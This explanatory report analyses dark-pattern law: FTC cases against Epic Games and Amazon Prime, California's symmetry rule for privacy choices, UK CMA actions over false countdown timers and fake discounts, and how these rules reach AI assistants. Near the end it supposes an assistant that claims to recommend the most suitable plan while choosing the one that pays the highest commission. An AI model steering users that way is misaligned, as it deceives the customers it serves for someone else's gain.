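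A button can be unfair when people don't know that pressing it will cost them money. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC alleged that its confusing button layout led players to buy items by accident. Some players were charged while trying to preview an item or wake the game from sleep mode.

Screen D, which locks the claims form until the customer buys Plan 1, is also a good candidate. A customer with no other way to reach the form can't reasonably avoid the harm, much as someone facing coercion has no acceptable alternative. State regulators handle most complaints about insurers, but the FTC could apply the same reasoning to other companies that lock customers out of something they have paid for.

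### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over the screens customers used to join and leave Prime, its paid membership. According to the complaint, Amazon showed shoppers a prominent button for joining and a much less noticeable link for declining. Some buttons for completing an order were not clearly labelled as also starting a membership. Joining could take one or two clicks, but cancelling online involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon employees called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war.

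The FTC accused Amazon of deception and of breaking the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a 2010 law that covers subscriptions with automatic renewal. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, ROSCA requires companies to disclose the important terms before taking billing details, get express consent, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. These duties are easier to enforce than a general ban on unfairness because the FTC can check a company's screens for each one.

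Shortly before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The ruling did not concern the size or colour of a button. Chun also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague, according to Goodwin's *FTC settles with Amazon over enrollment and cancellation processes for Prime memberships* (2025). The jury trial began on 22 September 2025, but the sides settled on its fourth day, so the jury never decided whether the buttons were deceptive.

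Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million customers had been affected, so the refunds average about $43 each. The FTC's evidence included internal documents in which staff called leading people into unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". Such documents matter because the FTC can win civil penalties under ROSCA only if the company knew, or can fairly be taken to have known, that it was breaking the law. Amazon's spokesman said the company and its executives had "always followed the law", as PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers* reports.

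The court order requires a clear and conspicuous button for declining Prime. Amazon can no longer label it "No, I don't want Free Shipping". That label was confirmshaming, and it was misleading because customers without Prime could get free delivery on larger orders. Amazon must disclose the price, renewal terms and cancellation procedure during sign-up, and let people cancel by the same method they used to join. Proskauer's *Beyond the click-to-cancel rule* predicts that the order will shape Amazon's operations for the next decade.

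The changes the FTC announced do not require the two buttons to match, so Amazon could probably keep a brighter button for joining, provided customers can easily find and understand the one for declining. The order binds only Amazon and two of its executives. It shows other companies what the FTC objects to, but it does not establish that the same screens would be illegal if another company used them.

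### California's symmetry rule

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) has a more exact rule about buttons. Section 7004 of its regulations requires "symmetry in choice", which means the path to a more private option can't be longer, harder or more time-consuming than the path to a less private one. In the version in force since 1 January 2026, the CPPA (2026) gives an example of an asymmetrical choice, in which the "yes" button is "larger in size or in a more eye-catching color" than the "no" button. Inside Privacy's *California finalizes updates to existing CCPA regulations* lists this example among those added in the latest update.

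The regulations also prohibit a business from offering only "Yes" and "Ask me later", because the customer has no way to refuse. A business also can't put "Accept All" beside "More Information" and make people take extra steps to decline. It can't use a countdown to hurry people into sharing their data for a "limited" discount if the discount isn't limited.

If a business obtains agreement through a dark pattern, the law treats the customer as never having consented. This gives companies a reason to check their screens even if a fine is unlikely, since they could lose the right to sell data they have already collected.

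Section 7004 also has a broader test, under which an interface is a dark pattern if it substantially subverts or impairs people's autonomy or choice. The designer's intent is relevant but not decisive. A business that learns its interface has this effect and doesn't change it is responsible, even if the effect was accidental at first. This would cover a designer who sees from sales figures that a colour is misleading people and keeps it. The rule would also make it risky for a company to ignore the results of its own automated tests.

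California's rule applies only when people consent to the use of their data or exercise their privacy rights. An insurer could sell Plan 1 with a bright button and Plan 2 with a plain one without breaking it. If the next page asked for permission to sell the customer's browsing history, a bright "yes" and a plain "no" would break the rule. The rule protects only the more private option, so a large "no" button beside a small "yes" seems to be acceptable.

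The agency has enforced symmetry at least once. In March 2025 it fined Honda $632,500 for several violations, including a cookie tool that took two steps to refuse advertising cookies and one to accept them. The cookie violation depended on the number of steps, which is easier to establish than whether one colour is more eye-catching than another.

### Countdown cases in the United Kingdom

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced consumer regulations based on the 2005 EU directive. It keeps similar main tests and a blacklist of banned practices, including false time limits.

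The bigger change is in enforcement. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide for itself whether a company has broken consumer law, fine it up to 10 percent of its global turnover, and order refunds. Previously, it had to go to court.

The case against the mattress company Emma Sleep shows how slow the old system could be. The CMA opened its investigation in November 2022 and sued in October 2024. According to Gowling WLG's *Misleading sales practices*, the company's countdown timers restarted when customers refreshed the page or the time ran out. In May 2026 Emma Sleep admitted using misleading timers and false claims of high demand, and promised the High Court that it would stop. It paid no fine for this, because the older law applied.

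Emma Sleep also promised not to advertise a "limited time" sale if a substantially similar deal continues afterwards (CMA, 2026). Without that condition, it could have disguised a false deadline by ending a 40 percent discount at midnight and starting a 39 percent discount a minute later. Simba Sleep, a competitor, agreed in 2024 not to use countdown clocks that give a misleading impression of urgency.

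The first fines for false time limits under the new powers came much faster. The CMA began investigating the furniture retailer Wayfair in November 2025 and fined it £4.8 million on 14 October 2026. Wayfair had advertised a "24-hour flash sale", but the products were still available at the same price or less when it ended. On the same day, the CMA fined Appliances Direct £1.2 million over flash sale banners whose discount codes kept reappearing, according to Retail Times' *Why are online retailers being fined for unlawful sales tactics?* (2026). The speed is partly explained by the fact that both companies settled, whereas Emma Sleep had refused to make the changes the CMA wanted.

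All of these cases involved false or misleading claims about time. Lewis Silkin's *UK consumer law revolution* (2026) describes the Emma Sleep order as drawing a clear line between legitimate promotional pressure and unlawful manipulation. That description fits a clock that restarts, but the order still permits a true deadline in flashing red unless the display creates a false impression. To challenge a true deadline, the CMA would probably have to use the Act's rules on aggressive practices or professional diligence, which are harder to apply.

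A company can also break UK law without saying anything false. The CMA fined the retailer Marks Electrical £720,000 for preselecting paid extras and charging customers for them without their express agreement. It also ordered refunds, averaging £15, for nearly 40,000 customers. The CMA could prove the violation from the checkout page and the bills, without measuring how much the preselected boxes influenced customers.

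### What a regulator must prove

The table compares the main tests. It leaves out the separate rules on subscriptions and preselected extras.

| Rule | Falsehood or misleading impression | Visual imbalance | Effect on decisions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC deception | Required | Not enough alone | The misleading point must be likely to matter to the choice | No separate proof |
| FTC unfairness | Not required | Not enough alone | No separate proof | Substantial, not reasonably avoidable and not outweighed by benefits |
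| California's symmetry rule | Not required | Enough alone | No proof needed for a more prominent "yes" | Not required |
| UK misleading practices | Required | Not enough alone | Must be likely to change a decision | No separate proof |
| UK blacklist on false time limits | Required, with the aim of rushing people | Irrelevant | Not required | Not required |

Falsehood is usually the easiest of these to prove. An investigator can wait for a countdown timer to reach zero and see whether the price changes. An imbalance between two buttons is almost as easy to check, but only California treats it as enough for a violation, and only for privacy choices.

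Effects on decisions are harder to prove because the same screen can affect people differently. A company's own experiments may be the best evidence, since they can compare thousands of customers who saw different versions. But a regulator would also have to find out what those customers understood, since higher sales alone don't show that anyone was misled.

Requiring proof of harm would exclude many trivial complaints, but it would also protect designs that mislead people into reasonable purchases. Someone rushed into buying a good mattress may have lost only the chance to compare it with others. A rule against falsehood covers that customer, which fits the view that manipulation can be wrong even when the outcome is good.

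### Precise rules and broad standards

With a precise rule, designers know what to do before they publish a page. A team in California can compare two buttons without expertise in psychology. But a designer who has to make the buttons match can still influence customers in other ways, such as asking for consent when they are hurrying to pay. California's general ban on designs that impair choice might cover that request, but the outcome is harder for the designer to predict.

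In the second half of the Emma Sleep case, the CMA sought a precise rule for discounts. It was concerned that the company advertised savings from "was" prices that hardly anyone had paid. It asked the High Court to require at least one sale at the higher price for every two at the discounted price. Under that rule, a shop that had sold 100 mattresses for £1,000 could sell about 200 at a discount before it had to withdraw the savings claim.

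In *Competition and Markets Authority v Emma Matratzen GmbH & Ors* (2026), the court refused. Emma Sleep had admitted several specific breaches, and for one product line the ratio was around 1 to 50,000. But the judge thought a uniform limit of 1 to 2 might be the wrong threshold, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK's consumer law revolution* (2026). He also thought it mattered whether the company had believed the higher price was realistic. A shop that offered a mattress for £1,000, found few buyers and then reduced the price would fail the ratio without having meant to deceive anyone.

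Stephenson Harwood's *Discount claims after Emma Sleep* summarises the legal question as whether the average consumer is likely to be deceived, which no single number can settle. Courts therefore have good reason not to turn this broad standard into a formula, but Parliament can still pass a stricter rule. In August 2026 the government said it would consult on adding fake discounts to the blacklist. If they were added, regulators would no longer have to prove in each case that the practice was misleading, as Lewis Silkin's *The UK consumer law revolution continues* (2026) explains. In November, a committee of MPs that had also examined countdown timers called for an explicit ban on misleading discounts before Black Friday 2027, according to Business Quarter's *MPs call for fake discount ban* (2026).

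A ban would still need to define a fake discount, so some of the arguments from the Emma Sleep case would return. False countdowns are easier to define because a regulator can check whether the offer ends at the advertised deadline. A precise ban makes most sense for cues like these, where a simple check catches nearly all the bad cases and few good ones. A simple check on visual prominence would often catch helpful designs, such as a red warning about an overdose. A broad standard suits visual prominence better, even though companies will complain that they can't predict how a regulator will apply it. They can reduce that uncertainty by testing whether customers understand both options and keeping the results.

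### How the rules reach AI assistants

UK consumer law already applies to AI assistants. The CMA published guidance on AI agents in 2026 and repeated the point on 24 November, when Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK. In its statement, the CMA (2026) said suppliers must present an agent accurately, explain its limitations and let people easily control how much it does without asking. Meta changed its terms and conditions after talks with the regulator, and the talks are continuing.

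The CMA is also investigating Microsoft over how it told customers about changes to their Microsoft 365 subscriptions, including the addition of its AI assistant Copilot. The investigation, which opened in July (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*), does not concern whether Copilot steers its users. The Muse statement, which deals mainly with information and control, is not about steering either. An insurer's assistant that displayed a false countdown would still break the same rules as an ordinary web page that displayed one.

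In the United States, the FTC has applied its ordinary deception test to AI products. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The case concerned advertising claims, but the FTC could use the same test if an assistant claimed to recommend the most suitable plan while choosing the one that paid the highest commission.

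California's privacy regulations also cover automated systems that make significant decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan. From January 2027, businesses that use such systems will generally have to tell people beforehand and let them opt out. The definition of a significant decision excludes advertising and does not list insurance among the financial services it covers. An assistant that recommends Plan 1 and leaves the purchase to the customer would therefore probably fall outside these rules. However, if it asked permission to sell the conversation to advertisers, its "yes" and "no" buttons would have to be equally prominent.
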